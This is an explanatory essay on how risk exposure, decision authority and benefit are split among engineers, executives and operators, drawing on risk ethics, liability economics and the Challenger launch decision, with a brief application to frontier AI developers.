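# Who bears the risk and who decides: engineers, executives and operators in hazardous technologies and at AI developers

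## Who takes a risk, who decides on it and who gains

The people who decide whether to run a hazardous technology are often not the people it would kill. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people on board died. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had opposed launching in such cold weather. Managers at Thiokol and NASA approved the launch, and neither they nor the engineers were on board.

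These groups differed in more than their exposure to bodily danger. The managers could order the launch or postpone it, and they were under pressure to keep to a schedule. The engineers knew the boosters best but could only advise. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that those who made the decision did not know of the engineers' continuing opposition, and would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Gain, information, belief and authority all tend to vary along with danger, and any of them might explain a bad decision, so it would be hasty to blame the launch on the managers' own safety on the ground.

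### Three roles

In 2007 the philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson proposed a model that sorts the people concerned in a risk into three roles:

- the risk-exposed, whom the hazard would physically harm if it came about;
- the decision-maker, the person or body with the authority to go ahead, delay or stop;
- the beneficiary, meaning anyone who gains if the activity goes ahead, whether in money, in standing or through use of the product.

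Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, calls the roles of taking a risk, deciding on it and gaining from it "distinct but compatible". One person can hold one, two or all three, which makes seven possible combinations. All seven could occur around an imaginary chemical plant that stores a toxic gas next to a town.

| Exposed to a leak | Decides whether the plant runs | Gains from the plant | Example |
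|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Plant manager who works on the site and earns a bonus |
| yes | yes | no | Town councilor who lives downwind and votes on the permit |
| yes | no | yes | Control-room worker on a wage |
| yes | no | no | Resident who neither works for the plant nor uses its products |
| no | yes | yes | Chief executive at a distant head office |
| no | yes | no | Safety regulator in the capital |
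| no | no | yes | Shareholder in another country |

Risk is split when some people are exposed to it and others decide on it. At most real sites the split is partial. For example, the plant manager in the table shares the danger with the workers, but the chief executive, who can overrule the manager, does not.

In Hansson's method, the analyst looks for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* for rollups, services that bundle transactions on the Ethereum blockchain to make them cheaper. Users of these services risk losing money. The researchers single out people who decide and gain without comparable exposure, and people who are exposed but neither decide nor gain. In 111 of the 129 projects they examined, whoever controlled the software could change it at once, leaving users no time to withdraw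 their funds. The researchers argue that such arrangements encourage risk-taking, but they counted how common the arrangements are and did not measure how the people in charge behave.

They also describe a borderline case. A user who risks a large sum to save a little on one transaction is technically a beneficiary, but in practice is in nearly the same position as someone who is only exposed to the risk. The same is true of a resident who buys one can of the plant's weedkiller a year.

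### Seven questions about a chemical plant

Hermansson and Hansson's model includes seven questions about how the three roles relate to each other. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) explains each question to apply it to a new type of nuclear plant. The chemical plant is a simpler case.

1. How far do the risk-exposed benefit from their exposure? The workers earn wages. Residents may get jobs or a better-funded school, or nothing at all. Some benefits have no obvious price, so an economic analysis answers only part of this question.
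2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? The town would suffer most from a leak, while the profits go to shareholders who live elsewhere. An analyst can raise this point without knowing how probable a leak is. It also matters whether the town already lives with other hazards, such as a refinery.
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? The company could pay the residents, but some may see cash as a bribe. It could instead pay for a clinic, or move the storage tanks away from the houses, which would reduce the danger itself.
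4. How far do those who run the risk decide on it? Residents may have elected the council that granted the permit, in which case they had some part in the decision. A family that moved in later had none.
5. Do the risk-exposed have all the relevant information? Information is relevant if it would affect what a person does. Residents who learned how much gas the tanks hold might object to the permit, or move away.
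6. Are there risk-exposed people whom nobody can inform or include? Some chemicals cause harm that appears only in the next generation. No public meeting can consult people who are not yet born.
7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? If the chief executive's bonus rises with output, the answer is yes. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand treat this as a question about trust, since residents may doubt safety assurances from someone who profits from their danger.

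The method does not combine the answers into a score. Hermansson and Hansson left the list of questions open to additions, and what counts as fair depends on the analyst's moral theory. Hansson presents the method as a supplement to ordinary risk analysis, which estimates how likely an accident is and how severe it would be.

The model can also show who should bear responsibility. The International Atomic Energy Agency's first safety principle assigns it to whoever is responsible for the facility. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand would assign it to those who "benefit from and decide to initiate" the activity.

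All of this concerns whether an arrangement is fair. An unfair arrangement can still lead to the same decisions as a fair one, so finding out whether people decide differently when others bear the risk requires a different kind of evidence.

### What people in different jobs know and can order

Engineers design the plant, work out how its parts can fail and set its safe operating limits. They usually know more about any one component than anyone else in the company. They can refuse to sign a document or warn their managers, but they can seldom cancel a project. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, needed management to set up a team to fix a joint in the booster. He warned in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that without such a team the company stood "in jeopardy of losing a flight".

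Operators here are the people who run a system while it is hazardous, such as reactor operators, miners and astronauts. They are usually close enough to be harmed. They know the state of the system from minute to minute, but often only through instruments. In 1978 an operator at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California dropped a light bulb into a control panel and short-circuited some of the sensors. The reactor shut down automatically, and the staff could not tell what condition it was in. Ohio University's *Book Review* takes the incident from *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of high-risk technologies.

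Perrow saw a conflict in what companies ask of operators, who must follow procedures that the engineering staff have analyzed in advance but also think for themselves when something happens that no procedure covers. Operators also work under what he called "production pressures". An operator may believe that nobody can obey every safety rule and still produce enough to keep the job. The power to shut a system down, where operators have it, may therefore be weaker in practice than it looks in the manual.

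Executives control budgets, staff and schedules, and can order a start or a delay. They learn about hazards mostly from summaries, and each layer of management may leave something out. They may also judge the danger differently from engineers. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Challenger commission, reported that shuttle managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers and technicians put it at 1 in 100 or 1 in 200.

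A company's directors oversee its executives. They can normally appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and they can refuse to approve a plan. But they meet only occasionally and depend heavily on what the executives choose to tell them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) recommends that AI companies adopt an arrangement already common in other industries, in which managers deal with the risks in their own area, separate risk staff check on them, and internal auditors report to the board. This gives directors a source of information other than the executives they oversee.

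### Perrow's four classes of victim

The three-party model puts everyone a hazard could harm into one group. Perrow divided that group by how people come to be in danger.

First-party victims are the operators, a group in which Perrow included other workers on the site. Second-party victims are people who use the system or work near it but don't control it, such as a ship's passengers or a driver delivering to a chemical plant. Third-party victims are bystanders, such as people on the ground where an airliner crashes. Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, harmed mostly by radiation or toxic chemicals.

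Consent weakens from the first class to the last. Operators and passengers have accepted the risk to some degree, although someone who badly needs work may not feel free to refuse a dangerous job. Bystanders have mostly not been asked to accept it. Future generations cannot be asked, and in Perrow's account they do not benefit from the activity either. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), Perrow argued that society should not use hazardous systems with unborn victims, such as nuclear power.

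Different technologies endanger different classes of people. A modern chemical plant needs only a few skilled people in a control room, so most accidents there harm few workers. The catastrophic danger is to people outside the plant. In December 1984, a cloud of toxic gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 2,000 people at once and perhaps 8,000 more later, according to the Ohio University review. According to the same review, accidents at US nuclear plants have had only first-party victims, and very few of those, as far as anyone knows.

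Critics dispute Perrow's wider theory that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other quickly. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues that careful hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accident, and that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone having predicted every way it might sink. The four classes of victim do not depend on whether Perrow's theory is right.

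### Bodily exposure and other kinds

A chief executive who lives a thousand miles from the plant could still be sent to prison (legal exposure), see their shares and bonuses become worthless (financial exposure) or lose their good name (reputational exposure). The word "exposure" on its own is best kept for bodily danger from the hazard, because the people in that danger may not be the ones who face the other kinds.

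The law deliberately shifts financial risk between parties. *Insurance and Prevention* notes that when someone negligently injures another person, the law can make the negligent party bear the economic loss, though the victim still bears the injury. The book also describes the Coase theorem, which holds that two parties will negotiate an efficient solution regardless of who initially bears the loss, provided both have complete information, bargaining costs nothing and competition is full. A company and the town next to its plant rarely meet those conditions.

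Financial risk can also shift away from the people in charge. Perrow thought that nuclear companies knew they could pass most of the cost of an accident on to their customers, whereas petrochemical companies had strong economic reasons to operate safely. Investors can spread their money over many firms, so one disaster costs them little. Managers have only one career each, so they may be more cautious than shareholders would like, even if they are in no physical danger.

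These differences limit what we can conclude from evidence. If decisions improve after executives become legally liable for accidents, that is some evidence of how legal exposure affects them, but not of what they would do if they had to live beside the plant.

### Frontier AI developers and two questions

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Deployment means making a model available for use. It is external when customers use the model, and internal when only the company does, for instance to write its own software. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out how they assess catastrophic risk and who approves development and deployment.

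Two questions arise. Does split risk change decisions? And is the risk split at frontier AI developers?

Being in physical danger themselves could make decision-makers either more or less cautious. Many people would expect them to be more careless with other people's lives than with their own, and that danger might well lower a person's acceptance threshold, the highest probability of disaster at which that person would still gain, on balance, from going ahead. But *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how language models make risky choices, cites research showing that people are often, though not always, more cautious when choosing for someone else than for themselves. The direction of the effect may also differ between a choice in an experiment and a decision at a company with a product to sell.

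For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch leads to misaligned incentives.

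Their survey does not quite show that the risk is split the way it is at the chemical plant. It covered 24 kinds of risk, including unemployment, false information and weapons, so "vulnerable" meant much more than physical danger. Being responsible for addressing a risk is also not the same as having the authority to approve a deployment. The people who run AI companies are members of the public too. A chief executive can live far from a chemical plant, but some of the catastrophes that experts fear from AI might reach everyone.

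## Why it could matter whether the decision-maker is in danger

Incentives are the usual reason to expect people to decide differently when others bear much of the risk. Someone who gains from a risky activity but loses little if it goes wrong has reason to accept more risk than someone who would bear the whole loss. Economists call this moral hazard, a term that comes from insurance. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1963 that an insurer would like the insured event to be outside the customer's control, but carelessness makes a fire more likely, and some customers commit arson. Paul Krugman's broader definition, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Hazard*, covers any case in which one person chooses the level of risk and another bears the loss if things go badly.

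Moral hazard does not require bad intentions. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* (Braynen, 2013) compares it to parking a car. A driver checks the locks twice and looks for a well-lit spot in a neighborhood that seems dangerous, but takes less trouble in one that seems safe. An executive far from a chemical plant could become less careful in the same way, without deciding to put other people in danger.

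### The acceptance threshold

Let B be the total gain to everyone from going ahead, L the total loss if disaster strikes, and p the probability of disaster. The expected loss is p × L, so going ahead is worthwhile overall when B is greater than p × L, or:

p < B/L

The legal economist Steven Shavell uses the same condition in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) to define when an activity is worth its risk to society.

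A single decision-maker receives only a share of the gain, g, and would bear only a share of the loss, s. That person comes out ahead, on average, when g × B is greater than p × s × L. Rearranging gives:

p < (g/s) × (B/L)

The right-hand side is the person's acceptance threshold. If g and s are equal, it matches society's threshold. If g is larger than s, the person will accept some risks that do society more harm than good. If g is smaller, the person will refuse some risks that are worth taking for society.

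If running a plant brings a total gain of $100 million and a disaster would cost $10 billion, counting deaths as well as damage, the overall threshold is 1%. The table compares this with the thresholds of three people.

| Who | Gain from going ahead | Loss in a disaster | g/s | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $100 million | $10 billion | 1 | 1% |
| Operator in danger | $10,000 | Own life, valued at $10 million | 0.1 | 0.1% |
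| Executive in the same danger | $2 million | Own life, valued at $10 million | 20 | 20% |
| Executive out of danger | $2 million | $1 million | 200 | Any probability |

For the executive who is not in danger, the formula gives 200%. Since a probability cannot exceed 100%, this executive profits even if disaster is certain.

If the true probability is 5%, the expected loss is $500 million, five times the gain. The operator would refuse to run the plant, but both executives would go ahead, although one of them might die in the disaster. That executive faces the same danger as the operator but has more to gain, so moving an executive's office next to the plant would not be enough. To lower either executive's threshold to 1%, the company would have to make that person liable to lose $200 million, or cut the gain. For the executive in danger, cutting the gain to $100,000 would lower the threshold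 to 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to hazard pay. The operator's threshold of 0.1% is lower than the overall threshold, so at a probability of 0.5% the operator would refuse a job that is worthwhile overall. A payment of $100,000 would correct this, but $2 million would make the operator as reckless as the executive.

The larger thresholds in the table rest on two simplifications. The first is that people put the same value on their lives however large the risk. Someone who wants $10,000 to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of death values their life at $10 million, but few such people would take a 1-in-5 chance of death for $2 million. Danger may therefore restrain highly paid people more than the formula implies. The second is that executives keep their gains whatever happens. If the company paid the $2 million only after the danger had passed, an executive who was not personally at risk would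 go ahead only if the probability of disaster was below two-thirds, which is some restraint but still far above 1%.

Taleb and Sandis (2013) turn the incentive argument into a moral rule in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*. They argue that anyone whose actions could harm others should face some damage too, whatever the context. They call the rule necessary but "perhaps" not sufficient, and the executive who shares the danger and still accepts a 20% risk shows why it might not be sufficient.

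They also describe a benefit separate from incentives, which is that reckless people who suffer the consequences of their own risks eventually drop out and stop harming others. A pilott who habitually ignores storm warnings, for example, may have their career cut short by a crash. This works only if recklessness leads to small accidents before a large one. It gives no protection against a first accident that kills the decision-maker along with a whole town.

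### Limited liability and too few assets to pay

A court can raise a company's share of the loss by making it pay damages, but only up to what the company has. Lawyers call a person or company that cannot pay in full "judgment proof", and Shavell showed how this weakens the incentive to avoid harm. An owner with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

Suppose the company that runs the plant receives the whole $100 million gain and has assets of $500 million. A disaster would cost $10 billion, but the company can lose only its assets, so it would accept up to a 20% chance of disaster, compared with 1% for society. If its assets were below $100 million, it would accept any probability.

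Shavell separates the decision to run a hazardous activity from the decision about how much care to take. Companies make both decisions badly when their assets are too small to cover the harm they could cause. Suppose a disaster would cause $10 billion in harm, but the company has only $500 million to lose. A $4 million safety system that cuts the probability of disaster from 1% to 0.5% would reduce society's expected loss by $50 million. It would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $2.5 million, so the company will not buy it.

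This assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the safety system, the company can spend $4 million on it and owe nothing after an accident, or go without it and face an expected payment of $5 million (1% of its assets). It therefore buys the system. Shavell found that the problem of too little care is therefore less severe under negligence. But a careful company pays for none of the harm it still causes, so it may run too many hazardous plants.

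Limited liability further reduces the share of the loss that falls on the people behind the company. Shareholders can lose the money they invested, but victims normally cannot claim the shareholders' houses or savings. An executive with few shares may lose only a job and a bonus. Together, these people would therefore pay at most the company's 5% in damages, unless a court holds some of them personally liable.

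There is still a case for limited liability. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of company for AI agents to operate through, describes limited liability as a subsidy to entrepreneurship that benefits society. The paper also points out that the law already makes owners pay in some cases, and that liability does not deter harm that owners had no practical way to prevent.

A company may also escape payment because nobody sues it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, treat this as a separate failure of the law. If victims sue after only half of all accidents, even a very rich company faces only half of the expected loss, and requiring it to hold more assets would not help.

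Shavell considers several remedies for companies that cannot pay:

- **Compulsory insurance.** A company with $500 million has little reason to buy $10 billion of cover voluntarily, since 95% of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear itself. If the law requires full cover, the premium makes the company take the whole expected loss into account. But if the insurer cannot see how careful the company is, the company no longer has a financial reason to take care.
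- **A minimum level of assets.** This keeps out companies that could pay little. It also keeps out some that could easily afford the expected loss, such as the owner of a chemical plant where an accident might cost several million dollars but the expected loss is $100,000.
- **Liability for others.** Courts can make shareholders or a parent company pay. This helps if they have assets of their own and can control what the company does.
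- **Safety regulation.** A regulator can require specific precautions, provided it knows which ones to require. Companies that comply still do not pay for the harm that remains.
- **Criminal penalties.** Someone with few assets may still fear prison, but society has to bear the cost of prosecuting and imprisoning people.

In a later article, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached similar conclusions about the first two remedies.

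Insurance would therefore reduce harm only if insurers check on their customers and charge careless ones more. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, applies this reasoning to frontier AI developers in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout argues that these developers have several reasons to take too little care. They are racing for market share, safety research is expensive and benefits their competitors, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Trout recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialized insurer that the developers own jointly. Saeri and colleagues also argue that competition discourages precaution, and suggest that liability or compulsory insurance could make developers bear costs that now fall on others.

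### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p as known, but in practice people disagree about it, as the shuttle's managers and engineers did. Suppose both groups would accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, which lies between their estimates. The managers would launch and the engineers would refuse, even though both groups were equally willing to risk lives.

The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes optimism, which concerns belief, from caution, which concerns choice. An optimist gives bad outcomes a lower probability than the evidence supports, while a cautious person avoids the worst outcomes even if this makes the average result worse. Putting optimists in danger may change very little, because they do not think they are in danger. Optimism can also be hard to tell apart from a lack of caution, since someone who profits from a project may find it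 easier to believe that the project is safe.

Missing information has a similar effect. A plant manager who works beside a corroded tank but has never seen the inspection report has no more reason to shut the plant down than an executive in another city.

A sense of duty can restrain people who bear none of the risk. Arrow's example is the physician, who does not suffer if a treatment fails. Society nevertheless expects a physician's advice to be independent of the physician's own income, and patients rely on this because they usually cannot judge the treatment they are buying. Arrow did not think that physicians always follow this rule, but he thought it had some influence on them. Professional norms may affect engineers in the same way. A decision-maker with a strong sense of duty acts as if s were larger than it is.

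Being in danger can also distort judgment. Frightened people may refuse a job that is safe, while people who have worked beside a hazard for twenty years without an accident may stop noticing it. People in danger also don't always say what they think. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, argues that they have incentives to appear more willing to take risks than they are. For example, a worker who fears losing their job may keep quiet about a dangerous valve.

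The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $100 million. Jonker argues that people can reasonably care more about the worst case than about the average. A town that cares more about the worst case would want a threshold below 1%, even if every incentive were sound.

### The argument from consent

Suppose the executive bore the same share of the loss as of the gain. If the probability of the loss were 0.5%, the executive would run the plant, because the expected loss of $50 million would be half the total gain. The people next door could still object that nobody had asked them. This moral objection does not depend on whether the executive had a reason to be careless.

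In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh its health risks. The neighbors bear all of those risks but receive only a small part of the benefits, and adding everything up into one total hides this. Hansson argues that each person has a right not to have others put their health or property at risk, though other considerations can override it. He also holds that risking your own life to earn a fortune is morally different from risking someone else's.

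Jonker makes a related point with the example of someone who breaks down a neighbor's door to save a person who is choking. Kicking the door in would destroy the door. Explosives might be easier, but they carry a small chance of burning the house down. Even if the expected loss to the neighbor is the same, using explosives needs more justification, because the neighbor may care far more about the house than about the average result.

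An obvious objection to a right to refuse every risk is that it would prevent most of what people do, creating what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". Each driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die, so if every resident had a veto, any one of them could stop people from driving through town. A resident could also stop a neighbor from heating a house with coal.

The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Hansson cites, saw a difficulty with setting a minimum probability of harm below which no one may object to a risk. People who believe in strict rights think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. They have no principled minimum for the size of a harm, so it is unclear how they would choose one for its probability.

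Another solution is to ask what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two well-known answers that conflict. John Rawls thought people would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average well-being. Rawls's answer favors the plant's neighbors more than Harsanyi's does.

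Hansson's own solution starts from the rule that nobody should face a risk unless it brings them a benefit that outweighs it. This would still ban driving, since most residents gain nothing from other people's journeys. He therefore lets people exchange risks, so a resident accepts the danger from other drivers and may drive in return. The risks exchanged can also differ. Someone may live near a factory whose products they never use and buy goods from another factory that endangers somebody else.

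That is not enough, because a society could give one class all the dangerous work and pay it just enough to leave it slightly better off than without the arrangement. Hansson therefore adds that a person's exposure to risk is acceptable only if it is part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to ...". Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, similarly balances two rights. People have a right not to face risks of serious harm from others without sufficient reason, but they also have a limited right to endanger others, because otherwise they would have very little freedom.

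Both accounts answer the objection about vetoes, but people will still disagree about what is equitable or what counts as a sufficient reason. Jonker's answer is partly procedural, in that the people a risky decision affects should take part in making it. When that is impractical, Jonker holds that the decision-maker should be especially cautious about losses to the most vulnerable. One of Jonker's reasons is the incentive argument itself, that the people in charge have reason to take more risk than those affected would want.

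The arguments about incentives and consent can support different remedies. An executive who moves next to the plant has a somewhat better incentive to keep it safe, but the neighbors have no more say in the decision. If the town votes for the plant, it has consented, but the executive is willing to accept as much risk as before.

### Evidence for and against the incentive argument

Because danger, gain, information and belief tend to vary together, the most useful evidence would separate their effects.

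These observations would support the incentive argument:

- The same people become more cautious when their own danger increases, while their pay, information and authority stay the same.
- Decision-makers out of danger go ahead even though they privately give the same probability of disaster as colleagues who want to stop.
- Among people in equal danger, those who gain more accept higher risks.
- Companies that could not pay for a disaster take fewer precautions than richer companies with the same hazard.

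These would count against it:

- Decision-makers who would die in a disaster take the same risks as those who decide from a safe distance.
- Decision-makers out of danger stop as soon as they learn what the engineers know, as the Challenger commission thought the managers probably would have.
- People take fewer risks when they choose for others than when they choose for themselves.

The third and fourth observations in the first list concern gain and financial exposure, so they would not show that bodily danger matters. Braynen cites a health insurance experiment by the research organization RAND that shows why the difference is important. People who had to pay more of their own medical costs did not smoke less or become less obese, but everyone in the experiment still personally faced the illnesses that smoking and obesity can cause. We can therefore infer little from the result about people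 whom the danger cannot reach.

Comparing people in different jobs can also mislead, because those who volunteer to fly on a rocket may be bolder than average. Even if astronauts and managers accepted the same risks, danger might be making the astronauts more cautious than they would be on the ground.

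## Accident inquiries: Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The inquiries recorded who had objected, who had overruled them and what each person knew at the time. These records are detailed enough to compare people who were in equal danger but disagreed.

### How cold affected the booster joint

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of segments. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) compare the design to a tall coffee cup made by cutting the bottoms out of several cups and stacking them on a whole one. Coffee would leak where the cups met. Thiokol sealed each joint with two O-rings, flexible rings of a rubber-like material. The primary ring sat nearer the burning fuel, and the secondary ring was a backup. The pressure inside the rocket reached about 1,000 pounds per square inch, and hot gas escaping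 through a joint could destroy it.

At ignition, pressure widened the gap between the joint's metal parts, and the O-rings had to spring into place fast enough to keep touching both sides. Thiokol's tests indicated that the rings could do this during the first 170 milliseconds, but that the chance of a good seal fell after that. Cold made the rings harder and the grease around them thicker, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. If it sealed too late, gas would get past it when the secondary ring might no longer be able to take over. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that pushing a cold ring into the gap was like pushing a brick into a crack, and compared a warm ring to a sponge.

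The engineers' main evidence came from a launch in January 1985, after a spell of extreme cold in Florida. They calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F, and they found soot in the grease behind the primary rings of two joints, "black just like coal" in Boisjoly's words. The evidence was mixed, because a launch at 75°F in October 1985 had also let some soot through, although less. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26 to 29°F.

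### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned of the forecast on the afternoon before the launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, asked for a teleconference with NASA. He told his colleagues that this should be an engineering decision and not a program management decision.

Stanley Reinartz managed the shuttle projects at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. On a first call, at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, he thought that Thiokol was only raising questions. His deputy thought that Thiokol was recommending a delay, and suggested bringing in more senior officials. Reinartz later confirmed to the commission that the decision not to take the matter higher was his.

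The main call began at 8:45 p.m. The engineers presented their charts, and someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He could not, and said he had been trying to get more data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. NASA asked Joe Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the boosters, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

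NASA's managers challenged this. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, argued that the data were inconclusive and that the seal would still work. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by standing by its recommendation.

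At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately. The Thiokol group muted its line and talked for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the sooty joints. Both men stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favor of launching at any point. In the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Boisjoly recalls that Mason asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly.

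Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives (Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins) decided to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no vote. The executives relied partly on tests in which Thiokol had cut pieces out of O-rings. These suggested that a ring could still seal after losing three times as much material as in the worst case so far. The executives also argued that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not.

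When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that he had done all he could, and that managers had a right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it to NASA.

McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers beside him in Florida. He said that Thiokol had not qualified the boosters for temperatures below 40°F, and that he would not want to be the one to explain such a launch to a board of inquiry. The second point was an appeal to legal and reputational risk. After the call he added that ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships would recover the boosters were also reasons to wait. The managers replied that these problems were not his concern but that they would pass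 them on.

### Who did not know

A problem with the boosters would normally go from Mulloy to Reinartz, then to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, and then to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich that night to discuss the recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the engineers' concern involved no violation of a launch rule and that his level of management had resolved it. At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told the director of Marshall that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it, and he told nobody else.

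Aldrich, Moore, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. McDonald discovered at the launch that Reinartz had not reported the engineers' concerns. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald was the one who alerted the commission to the teleconference.

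Nobody told the crew about the dispute either. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, told Mulloy that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours over whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

The senior officials said they would have stopped the launch, but they said so after seven people had died. Their response to another warning, on the morning of the launch, gives some evidence of whether they would have. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carries the crew), was worried that ice from the pad might strike it. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company thought it unsafe to launch. At a 9 a.m. meeting, the managers said only that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe. NASA's own engineers had calculated that the ice would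 miss, and Aldrich went ahead. The commission found that the ice did not cause the accident and that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but it still called the decision to launch questionable. So senior officials did not stop for every doubt a contractor raised, though near-unanimous opposition from the booster's own engineers would have been a much stronger warning.

### What danger explains and what it does not

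| Group | Bodily exposure | Knowledge of the O-ring dispute | Authority | Gain from launching on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol engineers | None | Knew the evidence best | Could advise, but had no vote | Indirect, through their employer |
| Thiokol managers | None | Heard the engineers' whole case | Could withhold the company's approval | Goodwill of a major customer |
| NASA managers at Marshall | None | Heard the first recommendation and the reversal, but not the private discussion | Could delay or take the matter higher | Kept to the schedule |
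| Senior NASA launch officials | None | None | Could order or postpone the launch | Kept to the schedule |
| Astronauts and other crew | All seven died | None | No part in the decision | The flight they had trained for |

The engineers who objected to launching Challenger were as safe as the managers who overruled them. Boisjoly, an engineer, and Mason, a manager, were in the same room in Utah, so a difference in personal danger cannot explain why they disagreed.

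Lund is an even clearer case, because he recommended against the launch and half an hour later joined the decision to approve it. The danger to him had not changed and the evidence had hardly changed, but he had switched from an engineer's role to a manager's. He testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but this time found itself trying to prove that the booster would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Once the engineers had to prove danger, their lack of data counted in favor of launching.

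Differences in what people stood to gain fit the disagreement over launching Challenger better than differences in the danger they faced. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. Hardy, whom Robison and colleagues quote, thought it obvious that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. If he was sincere, the managers at Marshall did not think they were accepting more risk, and the disagreement was about how risky the launch was.

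Everyone who took part in the decision was equally safe, but that safety may still have affected what they decided. Perhaps all of them would have asked for better evidence if they had been going on the flight, and Mulloy might have found "inconclusive" data less reassuring.

If the crew had been asked that night, the danger to their own lives might also have led them to wait for warmer weather rather than launch in the morning. On the first call, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Suppose an astronaut valued their life at $10 million and would have paid $1,000 to avoid a day's delay. That astronaut would have accepted at most a 1 in 10,000 extra risk of dying to launch in the cold, so even a mild version of the engineers' warning would have been reason enough to wait.

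We can only guess what the astronauts would have done. Astronauts volunteer for dangerous flights and may not want to be the ones who hold up a launch. They would also have had to decide whether to believe Boisjoly or the managers who told them the seal would work.

### One in 100 or 1 in 100,000

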